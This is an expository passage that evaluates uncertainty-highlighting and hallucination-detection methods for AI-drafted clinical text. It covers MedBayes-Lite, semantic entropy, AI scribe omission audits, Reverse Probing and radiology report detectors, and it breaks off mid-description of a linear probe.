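Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, applied the technique to clinical language models. The first version of their paper, from November 2025, promised "uncertainty maps" for tokens and layers. The token score is the average variance of the numbers that represent the token:

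U(token) = (variance of number 1 + … + variance of number d) ÷ d

Suppose each token had only two numbers, and the software ran the model four times. For "metoprolol", the first number is 2.0, 2.2, 2.0 and 2.2, and the second stays the same. The variances are 0.01 and 0, so U is 0.005. For a rarer drug, the first number is 1, 3, 1 and 3, and the second stays the same. The variances are 1 and 0, so U is 0.5. The rarer drug would be much darker on the map.

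The size of U partly reflects arbitrary features of the model. If one layer's numbers are twice as large as another's but vary in the same proportion, their variance is four times as large, so a designer would have to rescale the layers before comparing their colours. The measured uncertainty also depends on how many units the engineer chooses to turn off. In a later version of the paper, Hossain and colleagues tested PubMedBERT, a biomedical language model, on the same four-option exam questions with different proportions of units turned off. When they raised the proportion from 20% to 50%, the share of questions on which the model's confidence was at least 0.7 fell from about 20% to zero, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 33%.

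Repeated runs also take time. On another clinical model, Bio_ClinicalBERT, a single pass took 32 milliseconds and 20 passes took 119.

### A map of the chart or a map of the draft

The formula for U uses the tokens in the input, such as the patient's chart, so MedBayes-Lite's token map is very different from the highlights on a draft. Suppose the chart for the patient with double vision lists pyridostigmine, a drug for a rare muscle disease, and says to use the eye drops three times a day. The model copies the drug correctly but writes "four times a day". The map of the chart might be dark at "pyridostigmine", which was uncommon in the model's training data, and pale at "three", a common word. The map has no cell for the mistake because "four" isn't in the chart.

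A map of the input could still help a hospital find abbreviations or drug names that a model handles inconsistently, and those could be worth testing before anyone uses the model on real patients. But a doctor who saw "pyridostigmine" shaded dark beside a finished draft could easily mistake the shading for a warning about the draft.

A language model takes its own output as input, so software could compute U for "four" once the model had written it. U would then measure how stably the model represents "four" in this context. It would not show whether "three" was nearly as likely, which depends on the numbers at the previous position, where the model chose between the two words.

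MedBayes-Lite's original design had another use for the token score. Attention calculates how strongly each word should draw on every other word, and MedBayes-Lite proposed to subtract a penalty:

adjusted attention score = ordinary attention score − λ × U(token)

A larger λ reduces the model's attention to words with unstable representations. In medicine this could backfire, because the name of an unusual drug may be the most important word in the chart. The later version of the paper describes the penalty as optional and reports that λ was 0 in every experiment, so U had no effect on the results.

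### Adding up variance across layers

To colour the rows of a layer map, the software needs to work out how much of the variance in the output arose at each layer. Theorem 5 in the first version of MedBayes-Lite was meant to provide this. It builds on the law of total variance, which divides the variance of an output y around an intermediate state h:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | h)] + Var(E[y | h])

E[Var(y | h)] is the average variance that arises after h, and Var(E[y | h]) is the variance already present at h. The theorem adds both terms for every layer, which counts some of the variance more than once.

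A model with two layers is enough to show this. Let h0 be a fixed input, with h1 = h0 + e1 and y = h1 + e2, where e1 and e2 are independent sources of noise with a variance of 1 each. The variance of y is 1 + 1 = 2. The theorem's total depends on whether its terms refer to each layer's own output or to the final output:

| How to read the terms | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the layer's own output: new + inherited | 1 + 0 | 1 + 1 | 3 |
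| Variance of y, split around the state entering the layer | 2 + 0 | 1 + 1 | 4 |
| Correct contribution to the variance of y | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the top row, e1 counts once at layer 1, where it arises, and again at layer 2, where it carries over. In the middle row, each layer's terms already add up to the full variance of y, so summing the two layers gives twice the true variance. The error grows with the number of layers. If 40 layers each add noise with a variance of 1, the true variance is 40, but the top row's method gives 820 and the middle row's gives 1,600. A map based on the top row would also get steadily darker towards the last layer, even though every layer added the same amount of noise.

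A correct version tracks how much variance is still to come. Let V(ℓ) = E[Var(y | h(ℓ))], the average variance that remains in y once the state after layer ℓ is known. In the example, V(0) is 2 because both sources of noise lie ahead. V(1) is 1, and V(2) is 0 because the output is complete. Each layer contributes the drop from V(ℓ − 1) to V(ℓ), and the terms in between cancel:

[V(0) − V(1)] + [V(1) − V(2)] = V(0) − V(2) = 2

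The cancellation works for any number of layers, which makes this a telescoping sum. If the input varied, the sum would need one extra term at the start, Var(E[y | h0]).

This method also handles layers that amplify earlier noise. If y = 3h1 + e2, the variance of y is 9 + 1 = 10. V(0) is 10, V(1) is 1 and V(2) is 0, so layer 1 contributes 9 and layer 2 contributes 1. Adding up the noise each layer introduces would give 2 instead of 10.

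Estimating the correct decomposition takes a lot of computation. To find V(1), the software would have to fix which units are off in layer 1, rerun the remaining layers many times, and then repeat this for other sets of units in layer 1. A map of 40 layers would need the same procedure at each layer, which would take far more than the 15 runs that Hossain and colleagues generally used.

In the later version, Hossain and colleagues drop the theorem and say they do not claim "a holistic layer-wise propagation result". They keep the law of total variance for a single intermediate state, calling E[Var(y | h)] the aleatoric part and Var(E[y | h]) the epistemic part. Those labels don't follow from the formula. In the two-layer example, the aleatoric and epistemic parts are 2 and 0 when conditioning on h0 but 1 and 1 when conditioning on h1, although the model and the noise are the same. If both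 sources of noise came from dropout, neither would represent anything unpredictable about the patient.

### What the MedBayes-Lite experiments measured

Hossain and colleagues measure the calibration of answers in both versions, with more detail in the later one, but they don't test whether dark words or dark layers coincide with errors. The later version mainly uses BioBERT and PubMedBERT, which choose between the options of a multiple-choice question. These models don't write text, so there is no draft to highlight.

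On 3,683 questions from medical entrance exams, PubMedBERT's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Monte Carlo dropout reduced this calibration error to 8.7 points. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a single fitted number before the softmax, reduced it to 8.1 points without running the model repeatedly. Using both methods reduced it to 2.3 points.

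Dropout did not help the model rank its answers. Hossain and colleagues measured ranking with the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is low when a model's errors are concentrated among its least confident answers. The area was slightly worse with dropout, rising from 0.376 to 0.392. This result matters more for highlighting than the better calibration does. If dropout doesn't improve the order of whole answers, there is little reason to expect it to improve the order of words, though these experiments didn't test that directly.

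The researchers also used the combined method to decide when a model should leave a question to a clinician. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, PubMedBERT's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 57% to 82%, but the share it answered fell from 54% to 10%. The trade-off was more extreme when models trained on the entrance exams were tested on 973 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The rate of confident errors on serious topics fell from about 21% to almost zero, but at the 0.7 threshold PubMedBERT answered only about 25 questions and BioBERT about 2, which left little opportunity for confident errors.

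In another experiment, closer to what a word-level map would need to do, Hossain and colleagues altered details in 300 exam questions and checked whether confidence fell. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered it by 0.051 on average, and adding a contradictory symptom lowered it by 0.033. Changing a number, such as a vital sign, had almost no effect on confidence (a rise of 0.001), although the model changed its answer in 14% of these cases. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't detect implausible numbers, and note that this matters for doses and laboratory results. The test measured confidence in the answer, not U for the altered number, so it doesn't show whether a token map would have been more sensitive.

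### Dropout in a closed model

The first version of MedBayes-Lite also reported results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but did not explain how dropout could have run inside them. Only OpenAI could switch off these models' internal units or read a token's representation, so outside researchers cannot compute U or a layer map.

Researchers can still ask a closed model the same question several times and measure how much its answers differ. This method, called sampling, varies only which tokens the software picks from the model's probabilities, whereas dropout changes the model's internal computation on every run. The later version of the paper treats sampling as a separate, more limited method and states that GPT models "were not run". The earlier GPT figures therefore aren't evidence that dropout-based maps work on closed models.

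Hossain and colleagues tested the sampling method on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 200 questions from each dataset. On questions about research abstracts, the model was right 52.5% of the time, and the confidence estimated by sampling was off by an average of 44.5 percentage points because the repeated answers often agreed but were wrong. When they asked the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, it was off by an average of 16.7 points.

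## Why can a word be uncertain but right, or confident but wrong?

Highlights can mark correct words because a true statement may have many natural wordings, and they can miss wrong words because a false statement may have a single obvious continuation. Both errors can occur even when the software computes every score correctly.

### Correct words with low probabilities

Suppose a patient has had a heart attack, and a model has written "She came to the hospital with a". It gives "heart" and "myocardial" a probability of 0.5 each as the next word. Whichever word the software picks, the model then completes the term ("heart attack" or "myocardial infarction") with a probability near 1. Both terms mean the same thing, so the model has put nearly all its probability on one diagnosis. But the chosen word has an uncertainty score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.50, and the entropy at that position is −(0.5 × ln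 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5) = 0.69. At a threshold of 0.4, the word would be red. The score rises with the number of equally likely wordings, so four would give a score of 0.75 and darker shading.

Lists have a similar problem. A patient's aspirin, metoprolol and atorvastatin can appear in any order. If the model treats every order as equally likely, the first drug it names has a probability of 0.33, the second 0.50 and the third 1. The uncertainty scores are then 0.67, 0.50 and 0, so the highlighting fades from dark to pale although all three drugs are equally certain. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes this difficulty with biographies. When a model regenerates a sentence, it may write about the person's family one time and profession the next, because the same facts can come in any order.

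As with "Anticholinergic", the start of a name tends to be darker than the rest. A model is also uncertain at turns in an argument, where the text could go in several directions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while working on competition mathematics problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. Two synonyms with a probability of 0.5 each are enough to put a word in that top fifth. Words such as "wait", "however", "because" and "suppose" had the highest average entropy, while word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas had the lowest. When the researchers made the model's choices less random at the high-entropy tokens, it solved fewer problems, so the uncertainty there seems to have been useful.

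*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports much the same distribution. The least uncertain 60% of tokens contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, and the largest contributions came mainly from transition words.

Most high-entropy words don't mark a change of direction. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, separated phrases that plan a solution, such as "let's try a different approach", from everything else. Fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens belonged to such phrases, and many of the others only varied the wording or the calculation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model splitting its probability between "company" and "company's", where the choice doesn't affect anything important. The paper proposes testing a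 token by swapping in the alternative, letting the model continue, and checking whether the result changes. In a clinical draft, replacing "heart" with "myocardial" should not change the treatment plan, but replacing "ischemic" with "inflammatory" might.

This evidence comes from reasoning text, and a discharge summary probably changes direction less often. A model can still split its probability between "However" and "She" at the start of a sentence, and a display would shade whichever word the model wrote.

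### Wrong words with high probabilities

A model can be confident but wrong when it favours a common disease over a rarer one. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptoms are general ones, such as fever, that would fit flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model that has learned to favour flu may give that answer almost every time. They argue that the three should have similar probabilities, which goes too far, since a doctor would also think of common illnesses first. But even a model with well-calibrated probabilities will be wrong about some patients. Suppose 95 of 100 patients with the same complaints have flu, and the model gives "flu" a probability of 0.95. The word is pale in all 100 notes but wrong in five, and those five patients may be the ones who most need a second look.

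Missing information is often the underlying problem in such cases. Ren and colleagues gave models between 1% and 100% of each patient's case, and diagnostic accuracy rose roughly in line with the amount. In one of their examples, a model is given stomach pain and fever as symptoms and diagnoses food poisoning, though appendicitis or a urinary tract infection would also fit. They therefore argue that a medical confidence score should reflect whether the information is sufficient as well as whether the diagnosis is right. A token probability does not measure sufficiency separately.

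An error can also make the words after it more predictable. Suppose a draft mentions a biopsy that never took place. "Biopsy" may have had a low probability, but once it is in the text, a site and a result become likely to follow. The display might shade "biopsy" and leave "showed no malignancy" unshaded, although the result is just as false.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this effect by comparing the next-token probabilities of Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) with those of a larger model. Entropy jumped where an unsupported claim began and halved within one token, while the disagreement with the larger model took three to five tokens to halve. A claim was also more likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one, 1.08 times as likely in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter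 model. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors after a supported claim (29% of the time, against 74% for the smallest), but their errors clustered more.

Some errors may cluster because the topic is hard. Chakrabarti compared only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Chakrabarti also ran an intervention, which gives better evidence. Adjusting the models' probabilities where they diverged most from the larger model's cut the share of later claims that were unsupported by 35% to 74%. The choice of token at those points therefore seems to cause some of the later errors. However, these models are small, and the larger model used for comparison can also be wrong.

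A model may also have learned the false statement from its training documents. If many of them repeat an outdated dose limit, the model would give the outdated number the highest probability because it is common in those documents, even though it is medically wrong.

### What later training does to the probabilities

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. This can weaken the link between probability and accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on exam questions before this further training, but matched it less well afterward. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links made-up answers to training that rewards fluency over admitting ignorance. Under such a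 reward, a model could learn to write "50 mg" rather than "the record does not give a dose" even when the record gives none.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers, and it can also lower entropy. In Wang, Xu and colleagues' experiments, the entropy of routine steps such as calculations generally fell sharply early in training. The models also solved more problems, so much of the extra confidence may have been justified.

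Training may change how dark the highlighting is more than it changes which words are darkest. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and compared the top fifth of tokens by entropy before and after. About 87% of the positions were the same. So a highlight that ranks words might still mark mostly the same ones after training that damages calibration, but neither team tested whether the high-entropy words were wrong.

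### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy is meant to remove the uncertainty that comes only from wording. In Farquhar and colleagues' version, the software takes three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The researchers used ten answers.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

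semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C), summed over all groups C

P(C) is the combined probability of the answers in group C, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the groups add up to 1. For a closed model that returns no token probabilities, P(C) can be the share of sampled answers that fall in group C. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version performs about as well.

Suppose the software asks ten times why the patient came to the hospital, and some answers name a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung:

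| Ten sampled answers | Entropy by wording | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 "heart attack", 5 "myocardial infarction" | 0.69 | 0 |
| 5 "heart attack", 5 "pulmonary embolism" | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 "heart attack", 3 "myocardial infarction", 3 "pulmonary embolism" | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| 10 "heart attack" | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the earlier example of two synonyms, which would no longer be shaded. *HalluScan* (2026) divides semantic entropy by its maximum, which gives a 0 to 1 scale that is convenient for a display. With ten answers the maximum is log 10, or 2.30, so the third row would score 0.27.

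Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on general, scientific and mathematical questions with models from the Llama 2 generation. Across 30 combinations of model and task, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. On Wu and colleagues' medical questions, however, both approaches averaged 0.53. They note that models often fabricate medical information confidently, which makes the entropy misleadingly low.

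The grouping can also be wrong. A model asked when a television service launched answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, and the software treated these as different meanings. Clinical terms could cause the same problem. An NSTEMI is a type of heart attack, so "NSTEMI" implies "heart attack" but not the reverse, and a strict comparison would put them in separate groups.

Semantic entropy takes much more computation than reading token probabilities. According to *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), it requires generating several independent answers and then comparing them, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers with ten different meanings require 45 comparisons, each in both directions.

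Longer drafts take more work to check. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and generated three new answers to every question. Asking specific questions also avoids the problem that a model can present facts in any order, because a question about the patient's profession can't produce an answer about family. But if a discharge summary had 30 claims and the software wrote two questions for each, it would need to generate 180 new answers before comparing any of them. The method scores whole claims, so it can't show which word in a claim is doubtful.

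### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy is 0 in the bottom row of the table whether or not the patient had a heart attack. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect errors that vary at random. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers "KRAS G12C" and sometimes incorrectly answers "KRAS G12D". If the model had learned the wrong target and always answered "G12D", semantic entropy would be 0. They state that their method doesn't address such consistent errors.

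In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on trivia and science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning. Across four models, semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. This drop largely follows from the definition, since answers that all have the same meaning get the lowest possible semantic entropy. A score based on token probabilities also did worse on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 for other errors.

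Tan and colleagues also compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. They suggest misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause but did not test this.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal numbers of the model that wrote the answer. Adding another model's internal numbers raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.10.

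Errors that build on an earlier error are also hard to detect with semantic entropy. In Chakrabarti's tests, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than for those that started a run. The fabrications that followed another were nearly four times as common as those that started a run.

### Missing facts have no word to shade

All the scores described so far apply to text the model wrote. If a draft leaves out a penicillin allergy, there is no token for the missing allergy to highlight. The model may have given some probability to a sentence about the allergy when it began a different one. Entropy could be high at that point, but the shading would fall on the first word of the sentence the model wrote, and a doctor could not tell from it that the alternative was an allergy warning.

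In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft a note from a consultation. They ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through the products and got 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 possible errors that seemed important, and a third settled disagreements. After this check, 618 remained, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one. Some of the 618 are repeats, and the researchers estimate that they represent about 265 distinct errors.

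Omissions made up 143 of the 618 findings, or 23.1%. In one case, a clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note recorded the advice but not the diagnosis. Each word of such a note could be correct, and highlighting uncertain words would not mark the missing diagnosis.

In three earlier audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors. Much of the gap probably comes from what each audit counted. Fox and colleagues told their reviewing models to reject a candidate whenever they could justify it, and the models accepted only 6.1% of the proposed omissions, compared with 24.6% of the proposed fabrications. Reviewers can check an invented fact against the transcript, but to identify an omission they must judge what the note should have contained. The reviewers also counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected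 omissions, 10 were rejected for this reason, and 26 others concerned facts that the reviewers considered unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note.

To measure the effect of the standard, Fox and colleagues gave one reviewing model the same evidence with a more lenient instruction, and it accepted 79.0% of the candidates instead of 9.3%. But the share of accepted errors that were omissions varied only from 22% to 34% across the four standards they compared, so strictness alone can't explain the gap with the earlier audits. Those audits also used different products, consultations and ways of finding errors. The results are closer for the share of notes with an omission, which doesn't depend on how many other errors an audit counts. It was 15.4%, compared with 18% in an earlier pilot in which doctors checked their own AI-drafted notes.

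Even a highlight that marked every wrong word would miss nearly a quarter of the errors by Fox and colleagues' count, and more than half by the earlier counts.

Asking another AI model to check the draft doesn't easily solve this. In a companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same team built 500 pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single error. The checking models saw the transcript and scored each note. When the error was an addition or alteration, eight versions of the check gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Doctors may not share this weakness. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, they caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each.

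Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to check. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Doing this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt containing the whole procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions performed poorly when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, and their thresholds had to be reset for notes from real products. The single prompt returned only a score, but the separate steps named the missing fact, which a display could list beside the draft.

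## Do highlighted words coincide with errors in clinical summaries?

Xiao and colleagues tested whether uncertainty coincides with errors by using Reverse Probing on the 200 discharge summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues annotated. They believe these are the only public clinical summaries in which experts have marked the unsupported spans. On the summaries by doctors, the simplest uncertainty score identified the marked words no better than guessing. A classifier trained on the experts' marks did far better, but its advantage was much smaller on the summaries by language models, which are the ones highlighting is meant for.

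### What the experts marked

The two annotators marked 286 unsupported spans in the 100 summaries by doctors and 114 in the 100 by models. Hegselmann and colleagues sorted these spans into eleven types. Only 15 of the spans in the doctors' summaries and 7 in the models' contradicted the chart. The most common type was an unsupported word, such as "mild" in front of a pneumonia whose severity the chart did not give. One summary by a model included both that "mild" and an instruction to the patient to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to a dose that the chart did not mention. Both count as unsupported, although a wrong dose could do much more harm.

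Studies also differ in what they count as support. Hegselmann and colleagues accepted general medical advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, even if the chart did not contain it. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) requires the evidence to state or clearly paraphrase every meaningful detail, and does not accept outside knowledge or clinical plausibility as support. A highlight on general advice missing from the chart could therefore mark an error under the second rule but an acceptable statement under the first.

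The annotators often disagreed before they discussed their marks. Hegselmann and colleagues measured the overlap with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.48 for summaries written by doctors and 0.44 for those written by models. A detector that exactly reproduced one annotator's marks would therefore have scored below 0.5 against the other's. Each annotator also needed 12 to 18 minutes per summary, which helps explain why so little data of this kind exists.

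GPT-4 did poorly when Hegselmann and colleagues asked it to find the same spans. On the models' summaries, 13% of the spans it flagged were right, and it found 21.5% of the annotated ones. On the doctors' summaries, both figures were about 20%.

### Entropy on the doctors' summaries

Xiao and colleagues ran each finished summary through an open model and computed the entropy at every token. With two models trained on medical text, BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B, the AUROC on the doctors' summaries was 0.43 and 0.48. The AUPRC was 0.066 and 0.077, and guessing would score about 0.073. A doctor who checked the words with the highest entropy first would have found unsupported statements no faster than one who checked words at random.

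An AUROC below 0.5 means that unsupported tokens tended to have slightly lower entropy than supported ones. This is plausible for text written by doctors. A doctor who knows that the patient has an appointment in two weeks may write "follow up in two weeks" even if the chart section doesn't mention it, and that phrase is very predictable.

The length of the marked spans probably contributes too. Ren and colleagues found that only the first token of "Anticholinergic Toxicity" had a low probability. If an expert marked all five tokens of that phrase and an entropy map darkened only the first, the other four would count as misses.

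Seven other existing methods also did badly on the doctors' summaries. The highest AUPRC any of the eight methods reached with any model was 0.13.

### Reading the summary with and without the chart

Reverse Probing looks for signs that the chart supports each word. It works in four steps:

1. Run the finished summary through an open model together with the chart section that the annotators used, and record the model's probabilities and internal numbers at every token.
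2. Run the summary through the same model again without the chart.
3. Describe each token by several hundred measurements, including how much its probability changed between the two runs.
4. Train a classifier on 80% of the data to predict which tokens the experts marked, and test it on the rest.

Two of the measurements are:

change in probability = P(token, with the chart) − P(token, without the chart)

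energy = −log Σ exp(z(i)), summed over all tokens i in the vocabulary

Here z(i) is the raw score that the model gives token i before the softmax. Suppose the chart says to use eye drops three times a day, and "three" and "four" are the only candidates for the next word:

| | Without the chart | With the chart | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of "three" | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Raw score of "four" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
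| Probability of "three" | 0.50 | 0.95 | +0.45 |
| Probability of "four" | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| Energy | −3.69 | −6.05 | −2.36 |

Giving the model the chart lowers the probability of "four" by 0.45, which suggests a conflict if the draft has that word, and raises the probability of "three" by the same amount. The energy falls by 2.36 whichever word the draft has, because it depends on all the candidates. A large change in energy therefore indicates that the chart matters at this position, and the change in probability indicates whether the chart supports the word in the draft.

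Energy also contains information that probabilities lack. Raw scores of 13 and 13 would give the two words the same probabilities as scores of 3 and 3, but the energy would be −13.69 instead of −3.69.

A small change between the runs can mean that the chart contains nothing about the statement, or that the word, like "the", is predictable with or without a chart. The classifier therefore needs other measurements. One of the most useful was the average probability of the five tokens on either side, since unsupported words tend to occur together. Others come from the model's layers, including the size of each layer's numbers and how much they change from one layer to the next. In total, the classifier uses 454 measurements per token for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 886 for those with 70 billion.

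The best classifiers were sets of decision trees, which can learn rules that depend on several measurements at once. The change in energy was the most useful measurement, but it accounted for an average of only 2.65% of one classifier's improvement in fit during training. Scores from the final output, such as those used for the simplest highlights, contributed the least.

Reverse Probing took less than 20 minutes, including training, for 100 summaries on one high-end graphics processor. Methods that generate many new answers, such as semantic entropy, took seven to eight hours.

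### Results for doctors' and models' summaries

For each model, the table gives the AUPRC of Reverse Probing and of the best of the eight competing methods. Random guessing would score about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the models' summaries.

| Scoring model | Doctors' summaries: best rival | Doctors' summaries: Reverse Probing | Models' summaries: best rival | Models' summaries: Reverse Probing |
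|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Xiao and colleagues describe the improvement over the best competing method as 2.9 to 6.6 times. That range holds for the doctors' summaries, but the same calculation gives 1.1 to 2.1 times for the models' summaries.

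Reverse Probing's scores may be lower on the models' summaries because unsupported tokens are rarer there, not because it ranks the tokens worse. These tokens are less than a third as common as in the doctors' summaries, which lowers any detector's AUPRC. With Llama-3.1-8B and all 454 measurements, one classifier had a higher AUROC on the models' summaries than on the doctors' (0.94 against 0.90) but a lower AUPRC (0.21 against 0.51).

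On the doctors' summaries, the rival methods' best scores were less than twice the level expected from guessing, but on the models' summaries they were 6 to 10 times that level. Uncertainty scores may work better on text written by a language model, so entropy's failure on the doctors' summaries doesn't prove that it would fail on an AI draft.

Some of the differences on the models' summaries are too small to rely on. With Llama-3.1-70B, Reverse Probing scored 0.19 using one type of tree classifier but 0.17 using the other, below the best rival's 0.18. With Llama-3.1-8B, the table's 0.28 came from a version with 204 measurements, and the best result with all 454 was 0.23. Picking the best version after seeing the test results makes a method look better than it would perform on new summaries.

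### What might explain the gap

Reverse Probing was trained on the experts' marks, unlike most of the methods it was compared with. One of those methods, a semantic entropy probe, also used a trained classifier, but it was trained only to predict semantic entropy. So the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better measurements from that of expert labels. A fairer comparison would include a classifier trained on the same marks but using only final-layer probabilities.

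Xiao and colleagues also had to adapt methods designed for text that a model is generating. For semantic entropy, they asked the model to explain each sentence of the summary ten times and measured how much the explanations differed in meaning. A model could explain "use the drops four times a day" consistently even if the chart said three times. The usual procedure would instead ask the model several times how often the patient should use the drops. The adapted version's poor result is therefore weak evidence against the original method.

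The test sets are small. A fifth of the models' summaries would contain only about 23 unsupported spans, so finding or missing a few of them could noticeably change the AUPRC.

Summaries of the same patient record may also have appeared in both the training and test data. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* that the 100 model-written summaries come from only 20 patient records, with five summaries of each. If Xiao and colleagues split the summaries at random, nearly every test summary would have had another summary of the same record in the training data, and the classifier could have benefited from having seen that patient's facts. Splitting the data by patient would prevent this.

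A classifier could also learn to recognize the source of the text. Two versions of Llama 2 wrote 40 of the 100 model-written summaries, and these contained 83 of the 114 unsupported spans. GPT-4 wrote the other 60, which contained 31. A classifier that gave higher scores to text in Llama 2's style would therefore look better than chance even if it couldn't locate errors. Recognizing that style might not help with newer models, whose style and mistakes are different.

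None of the six scoring models wrote any of the 200 summaries, so the results can't show whether a model's uncertainty while writing its own draft coincides with its errors.

Training also changes what the highlight means. Xiao and colleagues describe their score as an estimate of the model's uncertainty about a token, but the classifier learned to predict whether an expert would mark the token. A high score would therefore be correct for an unsupported word even if the language model had assigned it a very high probability. Highlights based on this score would warn a doctor about missing support, which is arguably more useful than showing the model's uncertainty, but the two need different labels.

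The strongest result, 0.60, is for finding unsupported statements in doctors' summaries, and those statements usually aren't errors. The results of 0.19 to 0.31 are the relevant ones for a clinician checking an AI draft.

### Radiology reports and long medical answers

*ReXTrust* (Hardy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested entropy on text written by the same model that scored it. MedVersa, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, produced reports for 58 patients. Hardy and colleagues divided each report into findings, such as "There is pneumonia". GPT-4o compared each finding with the radiologist's report, and a finding counted as an error unless that report fully supported it.

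Entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting these errors, much better than on the doctors' discharge summaries. Each score covered a whole finding, so it didn't have to locate the erroneous word. Chest X-ray reports also use a fairly fixed vocabulary, so there may be fewer synonyms to make correct words look uncertain. Fadeeva and colleagues' claim-conditioned probability, designed to remove uncertainty about wording, had an AUROC of only 0.65 here, although it had outperformed simpler scores on biographies.

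Hardy and colleagues also trained a detector on MedVersa's internal numbers, using reports for 231 other patients. Its AUROC was 0.88, but it was less reliable on some urgent subjects. Among the findings where it was most confident, its F1 score was 0.91 for those that mentioned pneumonia, 0.62 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 0.58 for tubes.

The detector scores whole findings, but it can also show how much attention it gave each word. Hardy and colleagues warn that high attention doesn't necessarily indicate a likely error. In one correct finding that ruled out a pneumothorax, the word "pneumothorax" received the most attention, yet the detector rated the risk of error at only 0.01. If a designer coloured words by attention, the doctor would see a strongly highlighted word in a finding that the detector had rated as low risk.

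*RadFlag* (2024) detects errors in radiology reports by generating further reports and checking whether they agree with each finding. It flagged 57 of 208 reports as having a high rate of errors. The flagged reports averaged 4.2 errors each, and the other 151 averaged 1.9. By those averages, the flagged reports contained about 239 errors and the unflagged ones about 287, so a radiologist who checked only the flagged reports would have missed more than half of the errors.

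For long answers, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tried to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers at each token:

score = σ(w · h + b)

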